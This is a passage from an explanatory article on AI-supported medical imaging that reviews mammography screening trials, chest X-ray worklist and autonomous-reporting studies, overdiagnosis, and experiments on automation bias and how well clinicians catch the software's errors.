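The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with only seven more false positives. Nobody measured the hours saved, but at the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assumed, 48,444 fewer readings would save about 970 hours.

Cancer was much more common in examinations with high scores. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, screening found one cancer per 14 examinations with a score of 10 and one per 212 with a score of 8 or 9. It found six in the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. A radiologist would spend around 100 hours reading low-score examinations for each cancer found, which explains the interest in leaving them unread.

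It is less clear why radiologists found more cancers with fewer readings. Lång and colleagues deliberately showed readers the score, expecting a low score to make them less likely to recall women with harmless findings and a high score to make them look harder. The marks may also have helped, and so may practice, since the gain in detection was 20% among the first 80,033 women and 29% in the full trial. MASAI tested the system as a whole, so its results cannot separate these causes. In Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Lång says her team is now running the software on the control group's images to see how the scores changed the radiologists' decisions.

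All the reading took place at one centre, with one brand of mammography machine, one detector and mostly experienced radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* therefore lists randomised replication in a second health system as a priority. That seems right, given how much scores can vary between machines.

### What "12% fewer interval cancers" means

MASAI's main outcome was interval cancers, because they tend to be aggressive and include the cancers that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, which is the source of the "12% reduction" in headlines. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible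 with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, which they judged acceptable given how much reading AI would save. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18% more, just below that margin, so AI-supported reading passed. To show a reduction in interval cancers, the whole confidence interval for the ratio would have had to lie below 1.

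The percentage is based on only 175 interval cancers, split 82 to 93 between two groups of almost equal size. If AI made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 41% of trials, which is what the reported p-value of 0.41 means. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

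Much of the coverage missed this distinction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* correctly reported the count as "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" but omitted the confidence interval. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* presented the count as an effect in its title, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) wrongly reported "significant decreases". *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), by an expert panel, correctly called the reduction nonsignificant.

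The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer larger than 20 mm (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively, and they are not independent evidence because the categories overlap.

Sensitivity improved by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers, which was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. About two-thirds of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and the rest from the uncertain difference in interval cancers. The value of the improvement to patients therefore depends on whether those extra cancers needed to be found.

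The result supports using one radiologist with AI instead of two without it, in a programme like the Swedish one. It does not show whether AI can be used without any radiologist. Jessie Gommers, the first author, told The ASCO Post that the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI".

### A prompt after a normal reading: PRAIM

Software can also withhold its marks until the reader has interpreted the examination. If the reader calls it normal but the software scored it very high, a prompt shows the suspicious area so that the reader can reconsider. This can catch a cancer that the reader overlooked, but not one with a low score. It cannot prevent a false recall, because the prompt appears only after a normal reading.

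PRAIM, a study by Eisemann and colleagues, used such a prompt in the German programme from July 2021 to February 2023. It covered 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and 12 screening sites. The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, also tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as "normal" in the worklist before anyone read them. PRAIM therefore tested the prompt and the tag together.

Radiologists in the AI group saw the prompt 2,233 times and changed their opinion 1,077 times. The changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one cancer for every 11 prompts. A second radiologist also read each examination and may have sent some of them to consensus anyway, so Eisemann and colleagues probably go too far when they write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. Nobody yet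 knows how many cancers were in the examinations where radiologists rejected the prompt.

After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjustment matters a great deal because the women were not randomly assigned. Radiologists chose whether to use Vara's viewer for each examination, and they could already see the "normal" tag when they chose. Some read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because their usual software could enlarge all four views at once. The AI group therefore had an easier mix of cases.

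The researchers discovered this while collecting data and had to change their analysis plan. They gave more weight to examinations that could plausibly have ended up in either group, based on who the readers were and whether the software had tagged the examination as normal. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. The recall rate was higher with AI before adjustment (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000) and slightly lower after it (37.4 against 38.3). The detection result held up in several checks, including a test with a dummy intervention that correctly showed almost no effect. But the recall result changed direction with the adjustment, which makes it weaker evidence than a result from a randomised trial.

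Vara employed some of the authors, monitored the software during the study, and updated its AI models three times. The researchers published their data and code, so others can test the adjustment. PRAIM's main strength is that it was broader than MASAI. It used five makes of mammography machine and did not select radiologists by experience.

Results from Denmark were similar. After its programme introduced AI-supported reading, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025). Readers' workload fell by a third. These are before-and-after figures, so other changes in the programme could have contributed.

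### Reordering the worklist

With triage software, a reader still sees every case as long as staff get through the whole list. Software that only reorders the list cannot correct a reader's mistake, because it gives the reader no new information about the image. Its benefit depends on whether earlier reading leads to earlier care.

LungIMPACT, a large randomised trial outside breast screening, tested this. Its analysis, reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026), covered 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors and other primary care staff had requested at five English NHS trusts. The software assessed the X-rays throughout the trial, and on randomly chosen days it also moved abnormal ones up the list.

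*AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, from University Hospitals Birmingham, reports that the median wait for a radiologist's report fell from 47 to 34 hours with AI reordering. The faster reports brought patients almost no benefit. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with and without reordering. For the 558 people with lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with reordering and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cancer stage and time to treatment were also similar.

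Thirteen hours is about 1% of 46 days, so the long waits must have come mostly after the report. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the study, says the trial left the rest of the care pathway unchanged. Faster reports might help if a CT slot were available for each suspicious X-ray. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the researchers advise against reordering worklists in this setting without such slots. Because the software ran in both arms, LungIMPACT does not show whether the software helped radiologists find more cancers.

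### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

The main objection to the breast results is overdiagnosis. ecancer's *Benefits of NHS breast screening programme outweigh the small risk of overdiagnosis* defines it as the diagnosis of a real cancer that grows so slowly it would never have caused symptoms. Unlike a false positive, which further tests rule out, an overdiagnosed cancer is confirmed under the microscope and usually treated, and the woman never learns that she did not need treatment. An independent UK review in 2012 estimated that breast screening prevented about 1,300 deaths a year and led to about 4,000 women being treated for such cancers, as *Screening Reduces Breast Cancer Deaths, at the Cost of Overdiagnosis* reported. Other estimates vary widely. Software that finds more cancers could prevent more deaths or lead to more unnecessary treatment.

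In situ cancers cause the most concern because many would never spread. MASAI found 68 with AI and 45 without. In PRAIM, detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, the most common form, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, and this rise accounts for more than half of the extra cancers. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could have been due to chance. PRAIM also found more invasive cancers of the lowest grade with AI and fewer of the highest, the opposite of what one would hope for. Fenton's study of the older software found a similar rise in in situ cancers but no rise in invasive ones.

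Hernström and colleagues reply that most of the 76 extra cancers in MASAI were not harmless. Fifty-three were invasive. The AI group also had 21 more ductal carcinomas in situ than the control group, of which 12 were high-grade, nine intermediate and none low-grade. It had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the control group. The European expert panel goes further and interprets the many small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

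The reply is less convincing for invasive cancers than for low-grade in situ ones, because an invasive cancer that would never have caused harm would probably also be small and free of spread when screening found it. In MASAI, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade.

Follow-up is a better test than tumour type. Two randomised groups of this size should contain about the same number of women with cancer. After screening and two years of follow-up, however, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. The AI group had 76 more cancers at screening and only 11 fewer afterwards. Apart from any due to chance, the remaining 65 must be cancers that were found more than two years early or would otherwise never have appeared.

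If the extra cancers detected in the AI group were found early, the control group should catch up at later screens, and the AI group should have fewer advanced cancers. If they were overdiagnosed, the gap in detected cancers should persist. The MASAI team plans to study the next screening round. The comparison will be harder to interpret if women from the control group have AI-supported reading by then, because it would start finding their harmless cancers too. Many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported reading.

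## Why human checks fail, and what strengthens them

The purpose of a human check is to overrule the software when it is wrong. The screening trials measured how well readers and software performed together, but not how often readers overruled the software's errors. Laboratory experiments can measure this because the researchers know which outputs are wrong, in some cases because they introduced the errors deliberately.

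A human check can fail in four ways. The reader may accept a false flag, dismiss a correct one, miss a cancer that the software did not flag, or, over time, lose the skill these judgements require. A remedy for one failure can worsen another. For example, a radiologist who becomes more suspicious of the software will probably accept fewer false flags but dismiss more correct ones.

### Accepting a wrong flag

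Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

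| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Experience made a bigger difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment with brain scans. When the software flagged a harmless vessel as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI. Only nine readers took part, so the difference between the groups is uncertain.

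One cause of these errors is anchoring, in which a number or opinion someone has just seen pulls their judgement towards it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured this pull in 28 pathology professionals. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from a real AI detector, which were accurate for about half the images and well off for the rest. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the participant's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the software's had a weight of 0.44, so a typical participant moved almost halfway towards the software's estimate.

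Moving halfway towards a second opinion is often sensible, and here it reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no time limit. But pathologists often need to know whether a sample has enough tumour cells for a genetic test, and one common test needs 25%. Following the software across that threshold did slightly more harm than good. Participants did so in 67 of 560 judgements, and were right 29 times and wrong 38 times. Some of the 38 may be ordinary variation, which can't be ruled out because nobody repeated the task without AI.

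Participants judged half the images against a 10-second countdown, and this time pressure raised the weight they gave the software from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 wrong crossings both with and without the countdown, but the average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with it and 19 without it. With so few cases, that difference is only suggestive.

People also follow bad advice from other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by about the same amount with either label.

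### Missing what the software missed

The absence of a flag can mislead readers too. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had 10 readers from the NHS breast screening programme interpret the same 60 mammograms twice, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI detector. The software did not flag the cancer in 14 of the 60 cases. On those cases, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten of the 14 cancers to five or six.

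The same readers did better with AI on the 14 healthy women whom the software wrongly flagged, with specificity rising from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these women, whose images carried three marks with suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers had marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. Or readers may have been less inclined to recall anyone in the second round, which would explain both the missed cancers and the better specificity. The experiment cannot rule that out because every reader worked without AI first.

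Eye tracking gives some evidence that readers search less where the software flags nothing. Taib and colleagues found slightly fewer fixations, moments when the eye rests on one spot, in cancers that the software had missed (0.44 per second, against 0.47 without AI). An earlier experiment led by Jessie Gommers, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, used 150 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reported that radiologists with AI spent more time on the flagged areas and less on the rest of the breast. Their overall accuracy improved. Concentrating on flagged areas helps when the software has found the cancer, but it could lead the reader to miss a cancer elsewhere in the breast.

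Detection software may reduce the performance of skilled readers the most. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of older detection software. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating, a loss that an average across all the readers would have hidden.

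Rarity makes this failure worse. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among overlapping objects, in a simplified imitation of airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggested that people see rare targets about as well as common ones but need stronger evidence before reporting a rare one. In signal detection theory, this is a higher threshold with the same sensitivity (d′).

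The effect also appears in real screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

Software that removes easy cases does little to help. In a comment to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe pointed out that if 0.4% of screened women have cancer, removing half of the examinations raises the rate among the rest only to 0.8%. Cancers that the software missed are rarer still. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, the detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity left 8,944 women unflagged, seven of whom had cancer. A reader checking those women's examinations at 50 an hour would encounter one cancer in about 1,280,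 or roughly one every 26 hours.

### Dismissing a correct flag

When most alarms are false, people respond to them less, a habit known as alarm fatigue. The first version of Epic's sepsis alert shows why it develops. In the 2021 outside test, which covered 38,455 hospital stays, only 12% of alerts were for patients who had sepsis, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have been right 88% of the time. Doctors would have had little reason to investigate any single alert for long, yet the habit of dismissing them would have harmed the other 12% of patients. (The model also gave no alert in two-thirds of sepsis cases, so its silence was no reassurance either.)

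Even when alarms are not the problem, readers underuse good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran one of the largest experiments on this, with 227 radiologists and 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays with the patient's history, the AI's probabilities, both, or neither. The researchers compared their answers with the average opinion of five chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

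The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's but became no more accurate on average, whereas patient history reduced their error by 4%. AI improved accuracy when it predicted with confidence that an abnormality was absent, or when the radiologist was unsure. These gains were offset by losses when the AI's prediction was uncertain, or when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong.

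To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists combined the two opinions:

log(final odds) = b × log(L) + d × log(own odds)

Here L is the factor by which the AI's output should multiply the odds of disease. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have b = d = 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20% (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI supplies new evidence that should multiply those odds by 10. The chance should rise to 71%, but with the estimated weights it rises only to 35%.

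Underweighting the AI would waste good advice but would not by itself make the radiologists worse. In the model, the harm comes from a second mistake. The radiologists treated the AI's output as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray, so they counted some of the evidence twice. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they tended to raise their own estimates, whereas someone who allowed for the overlap would have lowered them.

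These radiologists gave the software too little weight, while those in Dratsch's experiment gave it too much. Differences in set-up may partly explain this. Dratsch and colleagues showed their radiologists a single suggested answer from a system that had just been right ten times in a row. Agarwal and colleagues showed theirs probabilities and information on how well the AI had performed in earlier research. Neither result supports a general instruction to trust the software more or less. Such an instruction would trade one kind of error for the other, as moving a detector's threshold does. To improve the check, radiologists have to distinguish right outputs from wrong ones more reliably.

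Checking the software's output is harder when that output is a whole diagnosis. In a trial described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. The review suggests that a reader can check a flagged spot at a glance, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one.

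### Losing the skill to judge

Doctors who rely on software for long enough may become worse at working without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, comparing the three months before the centres introduced detection software with the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

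The study was not randomised, and the mix of patients examined without AI may have changed once the software was available. Season or other changes at the centres could also have contributed. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may have been searching less carefully because they were used to being prompted. If so, the effect might wear off quickly, but the study did not follow them long enough to tell.

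Learners may respond differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found that doctors who had trained with detection software later performed better on quality measures than those who had trained without it (*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, 2025). The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could explain the result.

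Some loss of a doctor's unaided skill may not matter for a patient whose examination includes AI. In a randomised trial cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, detection software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The loss matters when the software is unavailable or wrong, because the doctor then has to find the adenoma without help.

### What laboratory errors reveal about practice

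In most of these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than a working hospital would tolerate. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of Dratsch's 40 test cases, and the software was wrong in 28 of Taib's 60. Cancers were also overrepresented. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), for example, used equal numbers of women with and without cancer.

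Researchers need these proportions because a realistic set of 60 mammograms would usually contain no cancer. The experiments can show that wrong advice misleads skilled people, and they can compare groups of readers, but they cannot measure how often this happens in practice. We do not know whether they overstate it. Readers in a test may take less care because they know that no patient will suffer. But frequent errors may also put them on their guard, whereas software that is right for weeks encourages trust. Evans and colleagues' results suggest that people miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are as rare as they are in real work.

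The harm to patients also depends on how often the software is wrong. If a detector misses seven cancers among 10,000 women, a reader with 71% sensitivity on those cancers would find about five of them and one with 39% sensitivity would find about three, a difference of roughly two cancers per 10,000 women. MASAI had a net gain of about 14 per 10,000, so automation bias could have caused a loss of that size without it being visible in the trial's results.

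### The catch rate

The number that describes a human check most directly is its catch rate:

catch rate = wrong outputs rejected / wrong outputs shown

Hospitals can record how often doctors agree with the software more easily than they can record the catch rate, which is the share of the software's errors that doctors reject. But agreement does not measure the catch rate. Suppose the software produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and two doctors each reject 50. Both doctors agree with the software 95% of the time, but one may have rejected all 50 wrong outputs while the other rejected 50 correct ones.

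| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the software | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 0 of 950 | 50 of 950 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 0% |
| Errors after the check | 0 | 100 |

Doctor A removed every error and Doctor B doubled the number of errors, but a log of acceptances would look the same for both. A very high acceptance rate can still reveal a weak check. If the software is wrong 5% of the time and a doctor accepts 99% of its outputs, then out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong and the doctor rejects only 10, so the doctor catches at most 20% of the errors.

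The automation bias rate also depends on the denominator. Rosbach and colleagues report a rate of 7%, which is 38 wrong changes of mind out of all 560 judgements made with AI. This does not mean the participants caught 93% of the software's errors, because many of the 560 outputs were correct. If the software had been on the wrong side of the 25% line for five of the 20 images, 140 outputs would have been wrong, and the 38 changes would be 27% of those.

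A catch rate should also be compared with how well readers do unaided. In Taib's experiment, readers correctly overruled the software on 39% of the cancers it had missed and on 39% of its false flags. Working alone, they had done much better on the missed cancers and worse on the false flags.

### What strengthens a check

To measure a catch rate in daily work, a hospital has to know which outputs were wrong. It can wait for later diagnoses, or it can plant test cases with known answers, as Evans and colleagues did. A few test cases give only a rough estimate. If a reader catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 46% to 88%. With 70 of 100, it still runs from about 60% to 79%. But if the hospital plants too many, errors stop being rare and readers may do better than they would in ordinary work, so it makes sense to spread the cases over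 months and combine results across a department.

Planted cases can also serve as practice. In a 2007 study of simulated baggage screening, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to make people report rare targets more readily. Several failed, but short bursts of practice worked if targets were common and people learned immediately whether they were right. The benefit carried over to later periods when targets were rare and there was no feedback. A screening service could try such practice at the start of a reading session, though results from volunteers searching pictures of bags are weak evidence of how well it would work for radiologists.

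The evidence for general instruction is less encouraging. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received error-free suggestions. Because every participant had been trained, the trial cannot show whether training reduced the harm from the errors. Agarwal and colleagues showed their radiologists 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand and tested their understanding of the instructions, but the radiologists still combined the evidence badly. Agarwal and colleagues also cite later work in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from AI. Feedback on a reader's own results might therefore help more than further instruction about the software.

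Many protocols ask readers to judge the image before they see the AI's output, as MASAI did for its marks. This should protect their search, because they have no flags to concentrate on, and it records their unaided judgment. It does not solve the problem of combining two opinions. In one part of Agarwal's experiment, 35 radiologists assessed each patient without AI and then again with it, and the researchers report the same general pattern in every part of the study. Readers who have just committed to an answer may also be more reluctant to give it up when the software is right.

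Another option is to show the AI's output only when it disagrees with the reader. In PRAIM, a prompt appeared when the reader had judged a case normal but the AI disagreed, and it led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Such prompts interrupt less often than marks on every image, which should limit alarm fatigue.

More time would probably help a little. In Rosbach's experiment, participants relied less on the software when there was no countdown, but they made just as many wrong crossings. Agarwal's radiologists had no time limit and took almost three minutes per patient, yet they misjudged the AI's evidence. A cap on reading speed may prevent the worst checking, such as four seconds per case, without making the rest good. The software's marks also add reading time. In Taib's experiment, the median reading took 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

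This complicates the choice of threshold. AuntMinnie reports that Taib's team wants manufacturers to prioritize reducing missed cancers, since readers can often dismiss false flags, but without increasing the total number of flags. With a given detector, these aims conflict, because a lower threshold produces more flags, both true and false. The advice also depends on readers being experienced. Taib's readers had a median of 14 years' experience, whereas the beginners in the aneurysm experiment often accepted false flags.

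Explanations and incentives have not yet shown much benefit. The software in Rosbach's experiment displayed the cells it had detected and comparable example images alongside its estimate, and participants still made 38 errors by following it. The experiment had no version without explanations, so the explanations may have prevented other errors. Dratsch told RSNA News that automation bias may decrease if users feel accountable for their own decisions. Agarwal and colleagues tested a related idea by offering some radiologists a chance at a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference. A bonus is not the same as professional responsibility, but the result suggests that the radiologists' errors were not simply due to a lack of effort.

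Agarwal and colleagues suggest a more radical approach, in which either the AI or a radiologist decides most cases alone. Radiologists in their data often did worse with an uncertain AI prediction than without it, so a hospital could hide such predictions from them. When the AI is confident, it could decide without a radiologist. In their calculations, the best arrangement divided most cases this way and rarely used a radiologist assisted by AI. Those calculations cover two broad findings on chest X-rays, measure accuracy by agreement with five specialists, and depend on how much weight a missed diagnosis is given. The researchers also found that many more cases would go to AI-assisted radiologists if radiologists learned to correctly combine the AI's prediction with their own judgment.

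## Letting software decide without a reader

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that software should decide some cases alone, and some products on the market already do this in a limited way. Some clear images as normal and leave radiologists to read only the rest. Others issue a result, usually whether the patient should see a specialist. In both designs a clinician still examines the patients the software flags, so false alarms get a human check, but nobody checks the patients it classifies as healthy, so the main danger is missed disease.

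### Mammograms that nobody reads

On 2 September 2026 Vara, the Berlin company whose software the PRAIM study had tested, announced that the software had received European certification to report screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist. Vara calls this the world's first such certificate for breast AI. The software may report examinations it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads the rest. The certificate covers only organised screening, so it excludes women who come to a clinic with symptoms (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*).

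The certificate lets Vara sell this mode, but each programme decides whether to use it, and none is publicly known to have done so. Vara wrote in a post about the certificate that programmes "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow". NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes a more cautious approach, in which a trial of nearly 700,000 women will test whether most mammograms need one specialist instead of two. A specialist will still look at every scan.

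Vara, which funded PRAIM according to MedTech Dive, presents the study as important evidence for the certificate. Constantin objects that it tested a different mode. Radiologists in PRAIM read every examination, including the 57% that the software had tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues later calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group (95% confidence interval 4.9% to 29.9%) and the recall rate 15% lower.

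The loss looks small because the radiologists found only 20 cancers in tagged examinations, but they may have missed others that a reader who couldn't see the tag would have found. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a prompt. If they did miss cancers, the calculation understates how many would go undetected if no one read the images. Counting examinations also overstates the reading time saved. Based on mean reading times, the tagged 57% of examinations took up about 43% of the radiologists' reading time.

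### Why a high share of correct results proves little

Companies and hospitals often report what percentage of the software's "normal" results are correct. In the earlier example of 10,000 screened women, 70 of whom have cancer, a program that cleared everyone without analyzing any images would miss every cancer, yet 99.3% of its "normal" results would be correct.

*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem with real images. The researchers ran Mirai, an openly available model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer within a year, on 114,229 past mammograms from one US centre. Of these, 864 were from women diagnosed with cancer within 12 months. The researchers then simulated clearing every mammogram that scored at or below a threshold.

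| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations cleared | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Share of cleared examinations without cancer | 99.88% | 99.74% |
| Cancers among those cleared | 49 | 223 |
| Cancers among those cleared that radiologists had found | 30 | 141 |
| Healthy women spared a recall | 2,444 | 5,803 |

At the higher threshold, the software wrongly clears 223 cancers, a quarter of the total, yet the share of correct results hardly falls. Radiologists had also missed 82 of these cancers, so the 141 they had found are the fairer measure of the harm. In exchange, 5,803 healthy women would have avoided a recall, about 41 for each of those 141 cancers.

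Bernstein and colleagues also consider whether radiologists might read the remaining mammograms more accurately. If radiologists found 30% of the cancers they had previously missed in those images, the lower threshold would gain 39 detected cancers and lose 30. If they found only 10%, it would gain 13 and lose 30. Nobody knows the true figure, and the researchers chose 30% only as an illustration. Wolfe's point about rare targets suggests that a large improvement is unlikely, since clearing a third of the mammograms raises the share of women with cancer among those remaining only from 0.8% to 1.1%.

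Chest X-rays are a more extreme case. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies, including one from India with just over a million X-rays. By the reviewers' reconstruction of the counts, the software in the Indian study cleared 99.8% of the X-rays and was right about 99.9% of those, but it missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal ones, or a third.

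### Chest X-rays: Oxipit's ChestLink

Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, reached the market before Vara with ChestLink, which removes chest X-rays from the worklist when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. The software also analyses side views but can issue a normal report only for frontal X-rays of upright adults. ChestLink has the same class of European certificate as Vara's product. Sectra, a Swedish imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April (Sectra, 2026).

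*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports an outside test of AI software on 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists decided which X-rays were normal. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* identifies the software as ChestLink 2.6.

The software cleared 130 X-rays, of which 120 (about 92%) were normal and 10 were abnormal. One of the 10 was critical, with a faint sign of pneumonia. This is much better than clearing everyone, which would have been right only 28% of the time because 72% of all patients in the study had an abnormal X-ray. But the sample is small, and one critical miss in 130 clearances is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

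The hospitals' own reports had missed 39 of 597 critical X-rays, whereas ChestLink missed one of 617. The researchers point out that ChestLink aims only to avoid misses, so it leaves most normal X-rays uncleared, and that a radiologist equally reluctant to call anything normal could probably do as well. The difference therefore does not mean that the software reads X-rays better. Its caution also limits how much work it saves. ChestLink correctly cleared 7.8% of all the X-rays, and 11.6% of those from outpatients, who are more often healthy.

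A larger British study, described in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, compared ChestLink with clinicians' reports on 82,761 chest X-rays. Of the X-rays ChestLink called normal, clinicians had also reported 9,821 as normal but had reported 426 as abnormal. The researchers judged 15 of the 426 disagreements clinically significant. Because they used the clinicians' reports as the standard, they could not count abnormalities that both the clinicians and the software had missed.

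Results for one product do not carry over to another, even from the same company. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities*, Oxipit's ChestEye, which helps radiologists rather than replacing them, labelled 93 of 263 abnormal X-rays as having no heart or lung findings. A hospital that left X-rays with this label unread would miss far more abnormalities than the studies of Oxipit's ChestLink suggest.

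Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such software is ready for clinical use, but their evidence is weaker than this conclusion requires. Only two of the 11 studies were prospective, and they rated five as having a high risk of bias. Their most favourable large result came from an earlier study led by Vasilev. In the reconstructed counts, that study has no false alarms in 575,549 X-rays and classifies 45% of a screening population as abnormal, although the usual share in the review is 1% to 20%. The most likely explanation is that everything the software flagged was counted as truly abnormal.

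### Refer, or come back later

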